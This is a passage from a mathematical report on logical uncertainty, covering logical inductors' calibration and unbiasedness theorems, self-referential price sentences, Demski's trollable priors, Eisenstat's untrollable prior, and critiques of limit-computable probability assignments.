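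The theorem about quickly generated theorems is the case p = 1, since every weighting of a list of theorems has frequency 1.

Pseudorandomness is hard to verify for any actual list of sentences. Nobody has proved it for remote digits of π, and it depends on the market's own prices, because the weightings may use them. If independent tosses of a coin with bias p determined which sentences were true, the condition would hold with probability 1. A pseudorandom list need not approach its frequency at any particular speed, unlike the irreducible patterns of the Benford test.

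### Average errors that return to zero

The calibration theorems apply to any quickly computable list of sentences that PA decides, even if no frequency settles down. Let t_i be 1 if φ_i is true and 0 if it is false. For a given weighting, the average error up to day n is

(w_1 · (P_1(φ_1) − t_1) + ... + w_n · (P_n(φ_n) − t_n)) / (w_1 + ... + w_n).

The simplest theorem assigns weights to sentences whose prices fall in an interval, say from 0.75 to 0.85, and the weights fade to 0 at the edges. If the weights add up to infinity and the weighted share of true sentences converges, its limit is in the interval. If the share doesn't converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to some number in the interval infinitely often.

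Recurring unbiasedness means that, for every weighting, the weighted average error comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, and if it converges, it converges to 0. The constant forecast of 0.5 for "n is even" failed this stricter test earlier.

The trader in the proof shows why the theorem guarantees only that the average error returns to 0. Suppose that from some day on the average error stays below −0.20, so prices average more than twenty cents too low. The trader starts on day k and buys a small fraction of a share in each sentence, in proportion to the sentence's weight, until it has bought one share in total. The fraction is small enough that the errors before day k hardly matter. Whenever the trader finishes, the average error is still below −0.20, so it gains at least ten cents and can then start again.

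If the average error swings between negative and positive values, this strategy no longer works, because the trader may run out of money when prices have been too high on average. The argument therefore rules out only an average error that stays away from 0 on one side. An average error that keeps crossing 0 must pass closer and closer to it, because each new sentence changes the average less and less.

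### Answers that arrive too late

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which the swings never stop. The list consists of clusters with 1, 10, 100, 1,000, ... sentences. Every sentence in cluster k states that digit number Ack(k, k) of π is even, so the sentences in a cluster are either all true or all false. Ack is the Ackermann function, which outgrows every fixed tower of exponentials. Except for the first few clusters, the market has to price the whole cluster, and many later ones, before anyone could compute the digit.

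A price of 0.5 seems right for each sentence, but the latest cluster makes up about 90% of the list so far. At the end of a true cluster, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true, so the average error at that price is −0.4 or lower. At the end of a false cluster, it is 0.4 or higher. If the digits keep varying between even and odd, the average error crosses 0 infinitely often without converging to it.

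A trader can profit from these swings only by predicting the digits. Buying a thousand shares in one cluster is a single large bet on one digit, and a trader with bounded losses can't keep increasing such bets.

The average error does tend to 0 if the weighting picks out sentences so far apart that a program can compute the truth value of each one before the market has to price the next. This theorem is called unbiasedness from feedback. In the example, one could pick a sentence from one cluster, compute its digit, and then pick a sentence from whichever cluster the list has reached by then. The average error over these sentences tends to 0 even though the average over the whole list keeps oscillating.

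| Theorem | Which sentences count | What happens to the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Simple calibration | those with prices in an interval, with gradual edges | the share of true sentences returns to the interval, at least in the limit along some days |
| Recurring unbiasedness | any weighting that a quick program can write in terms of prices | the average error returns to 0 infinitely often |
| Unbiasedness from feedback | sentences whose answers arrive before the next one counts | the average error converges to 0 |

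The market can still price the clusters correctly. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger version of the pseudorandomness theorem, which requires the digits to look random only under "patient" weightings. These put at most a fixed total weight on the days between n and f(n), for some suitable function f. If f(n) always lies beyond the end of the current cluster, no large cluster can dominate the average. If the digits then look random under every patient weighting, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 0.5. On this list, the average error can be large on a particular day even if nobody could have improved the prices.

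### How open the limit stays

Logical inductors are non-dogmatic in the limit. If the price of an unrefuted sentence tended to 0, a trader could exploit the market, as in the previous section, by buying a share each time the price halved.

Similarly, if a program can list infinitely many sentences that are jointly consistent with the theory, then P∞ gives every finite conjunction of them a probability of at least ε, for some fixed ε > 0. A logical inductor that starts from pure logic therefore gives positive probability to the whole of PA, as the program-drawing version of Demski's prior does.

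A further theorem limits how low the probability of a single sentence can be. Let κ(φ) be the length of the shortest string of bits that makes a fixed universal program print φ. There is a positive constant C such that every φ that PA doesn't refute has

P∞(φ) ≥ C · 2^(−κ(φ)).

Applying this bound to ¬φ, with a suitable constant, keeps the probability of an unproved sentence φ at least that far below 1. The bound depends on the length of the sentence's shortest description, whereas the bound for Demski's original prior depends on the length of the sentence itself. A sentence with a million symbols gets a probability of at least C · 2^(−200) if 200 bits are enough to generate it.

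A trader that sets aside about 2^(−κ(φ)) dollars for each sentence φ illustrates why such a constant must exist (this sketch is added here). These amounts total at most a dollar. If the price of φ fell below a millionth of the amount set aside for it, the trader could buy a million shares. If no constant C worked, then for any number of shares there would be a sentence for which the trader could buy that many, and its plausible gains would have no limit. The trader can't compute κ(φ), but it can add to a sentence's fund whenever it finds a shorter description.

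Logical inductors can also predict sequences of observations. Add sentences b_1, b_2, b_3, ... to the language, about which the axioms say nothing, and let b_i mean that the ith bit of some sequence is 1. For any finite string σ, let P∞(σ) be the limiting probability that the sequence begins with σ. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with the universal semimeasure M, the uncomputable mixture of predictors behind Solomonoff induction. M(σ) is the probability that a universal program fed with random bits prints a sequence that begins with σ. They prove that for some positive constant C and every σ,

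P∞(σ) ≥ C · M(σ).

A common penalty for a predictor is the negative logarithm, in base 2, of the probability it gave to what happened. If C were 1/1,000, P∞'s total penalty would exceed M's by at most about ten bits, however long the sequence. But the guarantee applies to the uncomputable limit, so it doesn't bound the penalty for the prices on any particular day.

No inequality of this kind holds in the other direction, because P∞ gives positive probability to the set of sequences that encode completions of PA, and M gives this set probability 0. The theorem about infinite lists applies to P∞ here because a program can list the rules that such a sequence must obey, for example that the bit for φ and the bit for ¬φ differ. An algorithm can approximate M from below, so if M gave the set positive probability, a randomised algorithm could produce a completion of PA with positive probability,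 which Jockusch and Soare's result rules out.

### Sentences about the market's own prices

The previous section's sentences χ_n can use any rational number p strictly between 0 and 1 in place of 0.5. PA then proves

χ_n is true if and only if P_n(χ_n) < p.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that P_n(χ_n) tends to p. Suppose p is 0.80. If the price P_n(χ_n) were below 0.75 infinitely often, χ_n would be true on those days, and a trader could buy shares certain to pay a dollar. If the price were above 0.85 infinitely often, χ_n would be false on those days, and a trader could sell shares certain to pay nothing.

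The simple calibration theorem shows how close to p the prices must come (a consequence derived here). A weighting can pick out prices below p and give full weight to those at least 2^(−n) below it. Every sentence it picks out is true, so the share of true sentences is 1, outside the interval from 0 to p. The theorem allows this only if the weights have a finite sum, so they must tend to 0, and only finitely many prices can get full weight. The same argument works for prices above p. From some day on, P_n(χ_n) is therefore within 2^(−n) of p, though the theorem doesn't determine which day.

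Recurring unbiasedness implies that the share of true sentences among χ_1 to χ_n comes arbitrarily close to 0.80 infinitely often. At those points, the price must have been slightly below 0.80 for about 80% of the sentences so far and at or above 0.80 for the rest. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how confident you are that, at 10 a.m. tomorrow, your confidence in this very claim will be below 80%. The claim would become false if you grew sure of it and true if you grew sure of its negation.

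The market also prices ordinary claims about its own prices correctly in the limit. On day n, the price of "P_n(φ_n) is between 0.6 and 0.7" is close to 1 if P_n(φ_n) is inside the interval by at least a small margin, and close to 0 if it is outside by at least that margin. The margin can shrink to 0 as n grows. The guarantee does not cover prices very near an endpoint, and this exception avoids a contradiction with χ_n.

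Another theorem shows that, for large n, the expected price of φ_n on day 2n is close to its current price P_n(φ_n), so the market's prices don't predictably imply a later rise or fall. The expected price is calculated from the day-n prices of claims such as "the price of φ_n on day 2n will be above 0.3". But self-reference limits how far one can rely on a future price. If φ_n states that its own price on day 2n will be below 0.5, then "φ_n is true and its price on day 2n is at least 0.5" is refutable, and the price of this conjunction on day n tends to 0.

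### What a logical inductor cannot guarantee

The earlier results imply that P∞ violates the Gaifman condition, because it is coherent and limit-computable. They also imply that it gives some true Π1 sentences, including Con, probabilities below 1.

For any computable function f, let Con_n be "no proof of a contradiction from PA has at most f(n) symbols". Unlike Con, each Con_n can be proved in PA by checking finitely many proofs, so P_n(Con_n) tends to 1 no matter how fast f grows. Similarly, suppose a program runs forever but PA can't prove that it does. The probability assigned on day n to "it halts within f(n) steps" tends to 0, but the probability of "it halts" converges to a positive limit, because PA's theorems don't rule out the non-standard models in which the program halts.

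There are also no useful convergence rates. By the argument given earlier, no computable function gives a time by which each theorem's price will be close to 1. One can instead bound how many shares are bought by the trader that waits for proofs (a calculation added here). Suppose this trader, which buys theorems priced below 0.90, is number 10 on the algorithm's list and has a budget of one dollar. By the previous section's limit on gains, it can gain at most 3 · 2^(10+1), or 6,144, dollars. It gains at least ten cents per share, so it buys at most 61,440 shares. But this doesn't limit how many theorems are priced too low, because the trader ignores all other theorems while it waits for one proof, and the wait may be longer than any computable function of n.

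The criterion implies even less about prices on a particular day. Changing a market's prices on finitely many days never affects whether it meets the criterion, so every theorem above would still hold if every price were 0 on day 23, or on each of the first 10^100 days.

This makes it hard to draw conclusions about a single sentence, such as "program R prints 17 on input 32". The sentence belongs to many lists, including "R prints 17 on input n" and "R prints n on input 32", and the market's prices will eventually reflect the quickly computable patterns in each. But the price of any one sentence can still deviate from a list's pattern on the day that matches the sentence's position in that list. The only guarantees about the sentence itself concern the limit, where its price is 1 if PA proves it and 0 if PA refutes it.

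The Gaifman condition is one of the five desiderata that Garrabrant and colleagues list but do not claim to meet. Two others are efficiency and the ability to direct computation towards a chosen question. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and users cannot make it focus on a particular problem such as Goldbach's conjecture.

It is less clear whether logical induction meets the other two desiderata. One is to give sensible answers about what would follow if a provably false sentence were true. In 1993, for example, mathematicians could say that a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem would imply the existence of a non-modular elliptic curve. A market might give similar answers before it received the proof, but no theorem guarantees this. The last desideratum is that a new theory should gain support from old evidence that it explains. New traders do find patterns in old data,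 but the algorithm produces its "theories" only by enumerating all fast programs.

### Why not use a slow proof checker?

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the simple proof checker described earlier, which raises a sentence's probability from 0 to 1 when it finds a proof, is easy to write and gives the right limits to all theorems. Since so many of logical induction's guarantees concern only the long run, one might object that the proof checker would do just as well.

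Its limit is not coherent, however. A delayed inductor avoids this problem. It gives each sentence φ probability 1/2 until day 2^(2^L), where L is the length of φ, and then copies the prices of a logical inductor. It has the same limit as the logical inductor, so its limit is also coherent and non-dogmatic and dominates M. But it loses the guarantees about P_n(φ_n), because on a list of different sentences the delay for φ_n soon lasts well beyond day n.

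The table gives this report's own comparison of the three. It assumes that digits far out in π look random and that proofs appear very late on the lists in question.

| Property | Proof checker | Delayed inductor | Logical inductor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for theorems | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coherent limit | no | yes | yes |
| Non-dogmatic limit | no | yes | yes |
| P_n(φ_n) on quickly generated theorems | 0 | 1/2 | tends to 1 |
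| P_n(φ_n) for "this remote digit is a 7" | 0 | 1/2 | tends to 1/10 |
| Average error on that list | tends to −0.1 | tends to 0.4 | tends to 0 |
| Total for the ten possible values of a digit | 0 | 5 | tends to 1 |

A trader can exploit each failure. The trader can get shares in theorems from the proof checker for free. The trader can also sell the delayed inductor one share in each of the ten possible values of a digit, collect five dollars in total, and later pay out one dollar.

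The objection still has some force, because a market that works like the proof checker for 10^100 days and like a logical inductor afterwards meets the criterion. Ruling out such a market requires relying on a particular algorithm. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues limits each trader's gains from the first day, so it cannot keep giving away shares in theorems for that long to a trader near the top of its list.

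## Can the probabilities be updated by conditioning on proved theorems?

A logical inductor takes account of new theorems through its traders' budgets rather than Bayes' rule. Conditioning on each new theorem would be simpler. The reasoner would start with a computable prior that respects only propositional logic, such as the earlier one that gives each equation and each quantified sentence an independent probability of 1/2. After each proof, the reasoner would discard the cases in which the theorem is false and rescale the probabilities of the rest.

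*The Two-Update Problem, Part 2* gives a reason to want updating by conditioning. An approximation of Demski's prior is recalculated after a new proof, which generally gives a different result from conditioning, and this departure from Bayes' rule may cause problems.

### What a proved implication does

Suppose A and B are independent and each has probability 1/2. Someone then proves that A implies B.

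| Case | Before the proof | After the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A true, B true | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A true, B false | 1/4 | 0 |
| A false, B true | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A false, B false | 1/4 | 1/3 |

If A and B are independent and each has probability 1/2, conditioning on a proof that A implies B lowers the probability of A to 1/3 and raises that of B to 2/3. In general, such a proof multiplies the odds of A, P(A)/P(¬A), by P(B | A), because it eliminates the cases where A is true and B is false but none where A is false.

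Updating on proved theorems is often reasonable. For example, the axiom of choice implies that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size (the Banach–Tarski paradox). Learning this may well lower someone's confidence in the axiom.

When B is a theorem, "A implies B" is a theorem for any sentence A. Its proof is therefore no evidence about A, but conditioning on it still lowers the odds of A. Let A be Goldbach's conjecture, and suppose an adversary proves "A implies 1 + 1 = 2", "A implies 1 + 2 = 3" and so on for ten different sums. Under the prior with independent probabilities of 1/2, each proof halves the odds of A, and its probability falls to 1/1025. The adversary can then prove "1 + 1 = 3 implies A" and nine similar theorems, which bring the probability of A back to 1/2. Ten more theorems of this kind raise it to 1024/1025.

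If the reasoner also learned the ten true sums, the first ten implications would add no information and their effect would disappear. But the adversary can delay revealing those sums, and there are always more theorems that the reasoner doesn't yet know.

### Every computable prior has this weakness

Demski proves in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that a better computable prior does not help against a troll, an adversary who manipulates the reasoner while proving only true things. The argument has two versions. In the plain version, which he credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, the reasoner conditions on each theorem t. In the other, the reasoner conditions on □t, the claim that t is provable, since that is what one learns by reading a proof.

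The second version uses GLS, a decidable logic for reasoning about □. GLS includes the principle that whatever is provable is true, which PA cannot prove in general about its own proofs. It treats quantified sentences as unanalysed units, so it cannot be used to show that "every x equals itself" and "every y equals itself" are equivalent. In the table, ◊x means that ¬x is not provable.

| Provability version | Plain version | Where the argument uses it |
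|---|---|---|
| P is computable | the same | to construct a theorem that P underrates |
| P is coherent with respect to GLS | P is coherent with respect to propositional logic | to work out which cases a proof eliminates |
| P is weakly non-dogmatic: it gives no theorem of PA probability 0 | the same | to make every update possible, including later ones |
| 0 < P(◊x) < 1 | 0 < P(x) < 1 | to start with odds that one can raise or lower |
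| Each update is a Bayesian update on □t, for a theorem t | each update is on t itself | to multiply the odds by a known factor |

For the plain version, the adversary needs a theorem t for which P(t given x) is well below 1. To get one, the adversary can modify the program D from the earlier proof about computable assignments so that it estimates P(G given x) instead of P(G), where G is again "D prints 1". Then either G or ¬G is a theorem with conditional probability at most 5/8, and the adversary uses that theorem as t. Proving that x implies t multiplies the odds of x by at most 5/8. The updated assignment still meets the other conditions, so the adversary can repeat the step with a new theorem. Ten steps reduce a probability of 1/2 to below 1%. Applying the same method to ¬x raises the probability of x.

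Demski's own factor is 1/2, which assumes that an algorithm can compare probabilities with 1/2 exactly. The precise factor doesn't matter, as *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* points out for weaker adversaries, who may be unable to find the most damaging theorems. For example, the product of repeated factors of 0.9 still tends to 0. If P(t given x) is exactly 0, however, the probability of x drops to 0 and the adversary cannot raise it again. This can't happen to an undecided x if the prior gives positive probability to every sentence that PA does not refute.

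In the provability version, the adversary proves that x implies y, for some theorem y, and the reasoner conditions on □(x → y). If PA refutes x, it also proves that x implies every sentence, so the update rules out no case in which PA refutes x. The update therefore multiplies the odds of ◊x by P(□(x → y) | ◊x).

The post bounds this factor with a lemma that some theorem y satisfies P(◊y given ◊x) ≤ 1/2, but the proof of the lemma reverses an inequality. A reasoner who thinks that PA leaves most sentences undecided may find both ◊y and ◊¬y likely, so there may be no such y. The theorem still holds with a different lemma, derived here. If PA does not refute x, it cannot prove both x → y and x → ¬y, so the probabilities of □(x → y) and □(x → ¬y) given ◊x add up to at most 1. Running D against the first of these probabilities again yields a theorem for which the factor is at most 5/8. Since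 GLS proves that x implies ◊x, pushing the probability of ◊x towards 0 pushes the probability of x towards 0 too.

To keep the probabilities moving forever, the adversary needs sentences u for which P(□u) and P(□¬u) both stay positive. Demski shows that such sentences exist. If one of the two probabilities eventually reached zero for every sentence, an algorithm could wait to see which one did, and this would separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no algorithm can do. The adversary repeatedly interrupts the ordinary sequence of proofs. At the nth interruption, it takes the first n suitable sentences, cuts the odds of each sentence at least in half n times, and then at least doubles them n times. Some probabilities therefore come arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often.

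The same method works on sentences that PA will eventually decide, so a reasoner can be almost certain of a falsehood until it sees the refutation. The problem therefore matters even to someone who doesn't care about undecided sentences, whose truth no proof will ever settle. Demski's main concern is that reasoners might mislead themselves this way by looking at proofs in a bad order.

In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, he later called GLS a "highly questionable" model of bounded rationality. That weakens the case for the provability version but not for the plain version, which needs only propositional logic.

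### Conditioning on which sentence comes next

Demski also reports an objection that the reasoner ignores where the information comes from. Someone shown only blue balls from a pit should draw different conclusions depending on whether the person showing them chose at random or deliberately chose blue ones. He had not found a good way to model this for proofs.

*An Untrollable Mathematician* (Demski, 2018) presents a prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that includes a simple model of the source. It is the computable variant of Demski's prior mentioned earlier, which rejects a randomly drawn sentence only if it contradicts those already accepted in propositional logic. Eisenstat treats the order of the accepted sentences as the order in which the world reveals them to the reasoner. If the nth theorem to arrive is t, the reasoner conditions on "the nth sentence revealed is t" instead of "t is true".

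In the earlier four-sentence example, adding Con as an axiom gave Con2 a probability of 0.75, while conditioning on Con gave about 0.76. Conditioning instead on "Con is the first sentence revealed" gives 0.45/0.60, or 0.75 again. With Eisenstat's form of evidence, conditioning always agrees with adding the sentence as an axiom.

The adversary can no longer push a probability arbitrarily close to 0. Let g(x) again be the probability that a single draw produces x. Until the revealed sentences prove or refute x in propositional logic, either x or ¬x could come next, so the earlier bounds for Demski's prior hold after every update, and the probability of x stays between g(x) and 1 − g(¬x).

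Suppose g gives Goldbach's conjecture and its negation 0.2 each and divides the remaining 0.6 equally among ten true sums and their negations. After the adversary proves that the conjecture implies each of the ten sums, the conjecture's probability is about 0.29. This calculation was added here and neglects the small weights of all other sentences. The probability is below 1/2 because drawing the negation of any sum now refutes the conjecture too. But it cannot fall below 0.2, whereas the same ten proofs reduced it to 1/1025 under plain conditioning.

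Whether Demski's argument applies to Eisenstat's prior depends on the form of the evidence. The prior is computable, coherent in propositional logic and weakly non-dogmatic, so the argument would apply if the reasoner conditioned on "t is true".

### Why the order stops mattering

Under Eisenstat's prior, the probability of every sentence converges, whatever order the adversary chooses. A comment on the post gives a careful version of one step in the proof below.

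Suppose g(x) = 0.001. Choose a finite set F of sentences that includes x and leaves out a total weight of at most 0.000005. The chance that the process draws a sentence outside F before it first draws x is then less than 0.5%. The first draw of x determines whether the process keeps x or rejects it, and it rejects x only if the sentences it has so far imply ¬x. So whether the process keeps x depends almost entirely on draws from F.

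Revealed sentences affect these draws only by ruling out combinations of truth values for the members of F. There are finitely many combinations, so the adversary eventually stops ruling out new ones. After that, the probability of x can vary by less than half a percentage point, and a larger F makes this variation smaller.

The combinations that remain possible in the end depend on which sentences the adversary reveals, but not on their order. If the adversary eventually reveals every theorem of PA and nothing else, the limit is coherent over PA. This limit is Demski's original prior with the axioms of PA in place from the start (an observation added here). A list of sentences contradicts PA exactly if it contradicts finitely many of PA's theorems in propositional logic, so the tests in the two processes agree once all theorems are available. By the earlier results, no computable function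 therefore bounds the convergence time for every sentence.

### How much protection this gives

A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* objects that the bounds help with only a few sentences. Since the weights add up to 1, at most 100 sentences can have a weight of 0.01 or more. The bounds don't stop the adversary from pushing the probability of any other sentence below 1% or above 99%. Because the probabilities converge, large swings in any one sentence's probability must eventually stop, but the adversary can then move to another sentence. The objection seems right, and it matters for anyone who has to act on the probabilities before they converge.

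The reasoner's model of the source is also crude. It expects the next sentence to be an ordinary random draw, however selective the adversary has been so far. It also expects to see either x or ¬x eventually for every sentence x, which is false if only theorems of PA arrive.

*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* tries to let the reasoner learn further constraints. It adds randomly chosen programs that accept or reject lists of sentences within a known time. For example, a program might reject any list that contains both "program R prints φ" and ¬φ, which amounts to trusting R's output. The method drops any program that rejects the sentences revealed so far, and the remaining programs influence later predictions.

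A constraint can reject both ways of continuing a list. For example, a program that checks for only one simple pattern of contradiction may accept a list and later reject both φ and ¬φ as additions to it. The method then drops the program, so the reasoner becomes nearly certain that a constraint that has always held will eventually fail. The post suggests letting P(φ) and P(¬φ) add up to less than 1 and rescaling them, but leaves the details open.

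### Conditioning on arbitrary sets of sentences

So far the reasoner has conditioned on finitely many sentences at a time. Garrabrant (2015), in *No Good Logical Conditional Probability*, considers a function that gives a probability P(s | T) for every sentence s and every consistent set of sentences T, finite or infinite. He requires three things:

1. If T proves that exactly one of s_1, ..., s_k is true, their probabilities given T add up to 1.
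2. The probability of "r and s" given T is P(r | T) multiplied by the probability of s once r has been added to T.
3. Adding consequences of s to the given set, even infinitely many of them, never makes s less likely.

He proves that any such function is dogmatic, in that it assigns some sentence probability 1 conditional on a set that doesn't prove it. The proof does not assume that P is computable, so an oracle would not help.

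The construction starts from a sentence s that pure logic does not decide. If P gives s probability 0 or 1, there is nothing left to prove. Otherwise, choose a sentence r such that the axioms so far prove neither "s implies r" nor "s implies ¬r". One of s ∧ r and s ∧ ¬r has at most half the probability of s. If it is s ∧ r, add the axiom "s implies r"; otherwise, add "s implies ¬r". This reduces the odds of s by at least half. Repeating this step forever produces an infinite set of axioms T∞.

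T∞ does not refute s, because a refutation would use only finitely many of the axioms, and each was chosen to remain compatible with s. But ¬s proves every axiom on the list. By the third condition, the probability of ¬s given T∞ is at least as high as it was after any finite number of steps, so it must be 1.

Charlie Steiner shows in a comment that the third condition follows from the other two when T is finite. Garrabrant needs the condition for infinite T. He suspects that the theorem fails without it but leaves the question open.

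János Kramár replies in the comments that a good conditional probability need not cover sets like T∞, which probably no program can list. Benya Fallenstein answers that the construction can be made very simple by taking s to be Q(0) and the other sentences to be Q(1), Q(2) and so on, for a predicate Q that the axioms don't constrain. The only obstacle to listing T∞ is then that P isn't computable. Fallenstein finds it worrying to exclude T∞ for this reason, because a reasoner should be able to think about computations that exceed its own resources, and adds that the problem begins to look like one of self-reference.

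Kramár's restriction removes the contradiction, by an argument derived in this report. The program-drawing version of Demski's prior, started from pure logic, gives positive probability to every consistent set of sentences that a program can list. For such a set T, one can define P(s | T) as the probability that s and all of T are true, divided by the probability that all of T is true. This satisfies all three conditions. It is 1 only if T proves s, since otherwise T together with ¬s is also a consistent set that a program can list, and so has positive probability.

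### Giving up convergence, the form of the evidence, or the range of conditions

Comparison with the program-drawing prior also shows why plain conditioning fails for computable priors (again derived here). The program-drawing prior assigns a positive probability c to all the theorems of PA being true together. As theorems arrive, in any order, the probability that all those revealed so far are true falls towards c, so the conditional probability of x converges to the probability of x given PA. With a computable prior, c is 0, because a randomised algorithm has probability 0 of producing a completion of PA, as shown earlier. The numerator and denominator of the conditional probability then both tend to 0, and its behaviour can depend on the order in which the theorems arrive.

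| Method | The reasoner conditions on | Computable prior | Converges in every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain conditioning | t is true | yes | no |
| Conditioning on provability | t is provable | yes | no |
| Eisenstat's prior | t is the nth sentence revealed | yes | yes |
| Program-drawing prior | t is true | no | yes |

If the prior is computable, conditioning on t or □t does not make the probabilities converge for some orders of proved theorems. Demski still hoped that they might converge for a broad class of orders. He considered whether this class might include every order that an adversary with less computing power than the reasoner could produce, but thought this unlikely.

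The program-drawing prior keeps the usual form of the evidence and allows infinite conditions, but only those that a program can list, and a computer can only approximate the prior. Among the Bayesian methods, only Eisenstat's combines a computable prior with convergence whatever order the theorems arrive in. However, the reasoner has to assume that the sentences proved are drawn at random, which is plainly not how mathematicians work. Logical inductors don't need such an assumption, and their prices also converge in every order, but they do not update by Bayes' rule. Demski worries that such a reasoner would prefer to replace its own way of updating, because before seeing a proof it could expect better results from conditioning on the proof.

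## Is an assignment that is computable only in the limit of any use?

An algorithm can at best approach a coherent assignment over PA, and no computable function bounds the remaining error. At any stage, nobody knows whether the estimate is close to its limit, or even whether it is too high or too low. Mercier and colleagues conclude that such an assignment is as useless to finite beings as one that no formula of arithmetic can define.

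Lopez-Wild makes a similar point about computation in general. Once a program for π has printed 3.1415, we know that π lies between 3.1415 and 3.1416, whatever the program prints next. If the program could erase digits, we could learn nothing certain about π from the digits printed so far. His framework therefore allows only machines that never erase their output.

Statisticians also rely on limits, but in a survey they know how quickly the error shrinks. With 10,000 randomly chosen voters, the standard error is at most half a percentage point, and quadrupling the sample halves it. Mercier and colleagues say that sensible scientists trust such methods only if they converge at a reasonable rate, and limit-computable probabilities have no guaranteed rate. Conditioning on evidence doesn't help, because the ratio of two limit-computable probabilities is again only limit-computable.

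They are right that a coherent limit doesn't make the estimates useful. The delayed inductor described earlier has the same limit as a logical inductor, but its early estimates are worthless. But they judge an estimate only by its distance from the limit, which is a poor measure when the reasoner can't yet decide the sentence. Suppose the 10^100th digit of π is a 7. An estimate of 1/10 for that claim is 0.9 away from its limit, and a lucky guess of 1 is exactly right. Yet if remote digits behave like random ones, giving 1/10 to each of the ten values has an average squared error of 0.09 over many digits, while giving 1 to one value and 0 to the rest averages 0.18.

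So estimates can be good before they are close to their limits, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove guarantees about such estimates. Mercier and colleagues do not cite that work. They end unsure how to define a computable probability function that learns logically, and suggest requiring only that P(B | A, A → B) = 1. But any computable prior that respects propositional logic meets this requirement whenever the condition has positive probability. One example is the prior that gives "1 + 1 = 2" and every other equation probability 1/2. The requirement is therefore too weak to capture logical learning, and logical induction comes much closer.

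The objection about rates still applies to logical induction, since its guarantees also hold only in the long run. A user can, however, check the algorithm's record on sentences that have since been proved or refuted. This record is evidence, but it may be unrepresentative, because the sentences decided so far tend to have short proofs or refutations.

### Do different approximations agree?

Solomonoff induction has two well-known problems. Its prior depends on the choice of universal program, and no algorithm computes it. Its defenders reply to the first problem that any two such priors differ by at most a constant factor. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 then implies that the priors' predictions almost surely merge as data accumulate. Defenders reply to the second problem that computable approximations exist.

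Critics have argued that these replies conflict. A usable approximation that obeys the rules of probability is a computable probability measure. By Putnam's argument, described earlier, each such measure gives probability 0 to some computable sequence. A different approximation may give that sequence positive probability. Suppose one prior gives positive probability to something that another gives probability 0. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that the first prior then also gives positive probability to the event that the two move towards maximal disagreement as they receive the same evidence.

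For example, suppose one prior treats the bits as tosses of a fair coin, and another gives probability 1/2 to that hypothesis and 1/2 to the sequence 010101.... If the data follow the pattern, after twenty bits the second prior favors the pattern by about a million to one, while the first still gives the next bit probability 1/2. Defenders must therefore choose between a prior that nobody can compute and approximations that may keep giving different probabilities however much data arrives.

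Two coherent assignments over PA can disagree forever, even if both are uncomputable ideals (the rest of this comparison is derived here). One may give Con probability 0.9 and the other 0.2. Both already give every theorem of PA probability 1, so conditioning on theorems changes neither. Reasoners who use these assignments could come to agree about Con only by accepting evidence from outside PA, such as a new axiom.

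Whether two reasoners come to agree on the sentences PA decides depends on how the approximation works. If both keep recalculating their estimates and have coherent limits, their estimates for each theorem tend to 1, so they eventually agree. If both keep fixed computable priors and condition on theorems as true sentences, the troll of the previous section can move their probabilities further apart.

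Suppose two reasoners give Goldbach's conjecture probability 1/2 and treat it and all equations as independent. The first gives each true sum probability 1/2 and each true product 0.99, and the second does the reverse. Someone then proves that the conjecture implies each of ten true sums and that its negation implies each of ten true products. The first reasoner's probability for the conjecture falls to about 0.1%, and the second's rises to about 99.9%.

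### Asking for less than coherence

If Lopez-Wild is right that norms must be computable, reasoners need a weaker norm than coherence over PA. In *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) use computable probability measures to model bounded reasoners. These reasoners are guaranteed to converge to the truth on exactly the algorithmically random data streams, meaning those that pass every algorithmic test of a certain kind for typicality under the reasoner's own measure.

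This guarantee does not cover a stream that reveals, one by one, which sentences of arithmetic are true (a step added in this report). The stream encodes a completion of PA. Every computable measure gives the set of completions probability 0, and an algorithm can compute upper bounds on that probability that shrink to 0. The stream therefore fails an algorithmic test for randomness, so it is not random with respect to any computable measure.

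Hacking's weaker rules give little guidance before a reasoner finds a proof, but they are easy to compute with. At any time the reasoner has proved only finitely many theorems, so it can condition a computable propositional prior on them.

Daniel Garber took a different approach in 1983, motivated by cases like Einstein's discovery in 1915 that general relativity explains an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known of the anomaly for decades, so conditioning on it could not raise the theory's probability. What was new was the logical connection. Garber therefore added unanalysed sentences of the form "H implies E" to a propositional language, with the rule that

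P(H and "H implies E") = P(H and E and "H implies E").

He showed that a reasoner can obey this rule and still be uncertain about such implications.

A computable assignment can satisfy Garber's rule. For example, it can choose truth values for the elementary sentences at random, then make "H implies E" true half the time, except that it is always false when H is true and E is false. But the rule allows almost any response to a logical discovery. Suppose E is already certain, the theory H has probability 0.2, and "H implies E" has probability 0.5. Learning the implication raises the theory's probability to 0.3 if H and the implication are both true with probability 0.15, but lowers it to 0.1 if that joint probability is 0.05. Garber's reasoner must also recognise every propositional tautology, however long.

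In 2004 Gaifman proposed assigning probabilities within a limited set of sentences, where the reasoner must respect only the logical relations it can establish inside that set. If the set is finite, an algorithm can work out all these relations. The drawback is that the probability of a sentence depends on which other sentences are in the set. For instance (this example is not Gaifman's), the usual estimate for "91 is prime" is 1/ln 91, or about 0.22. If the set also covers divisibility by 2, 3 and 5, the reasoner can exclude these divisors, and the same heuristic gives about 0.83. Once the set includes 91 = 7 · 13, the probability is 0.

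*Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) builds on Hacking's idea and replaces logically possible worlds with personally possible ones, the ones the reasoner has not yet ruled out. The reasoner's probabilities must be weighted averages of the truth values in these worlds, and learning a logical fact means discarding the worlds that conflict with it. An algorithm can calculate these averages if it can determine which worlds remain.

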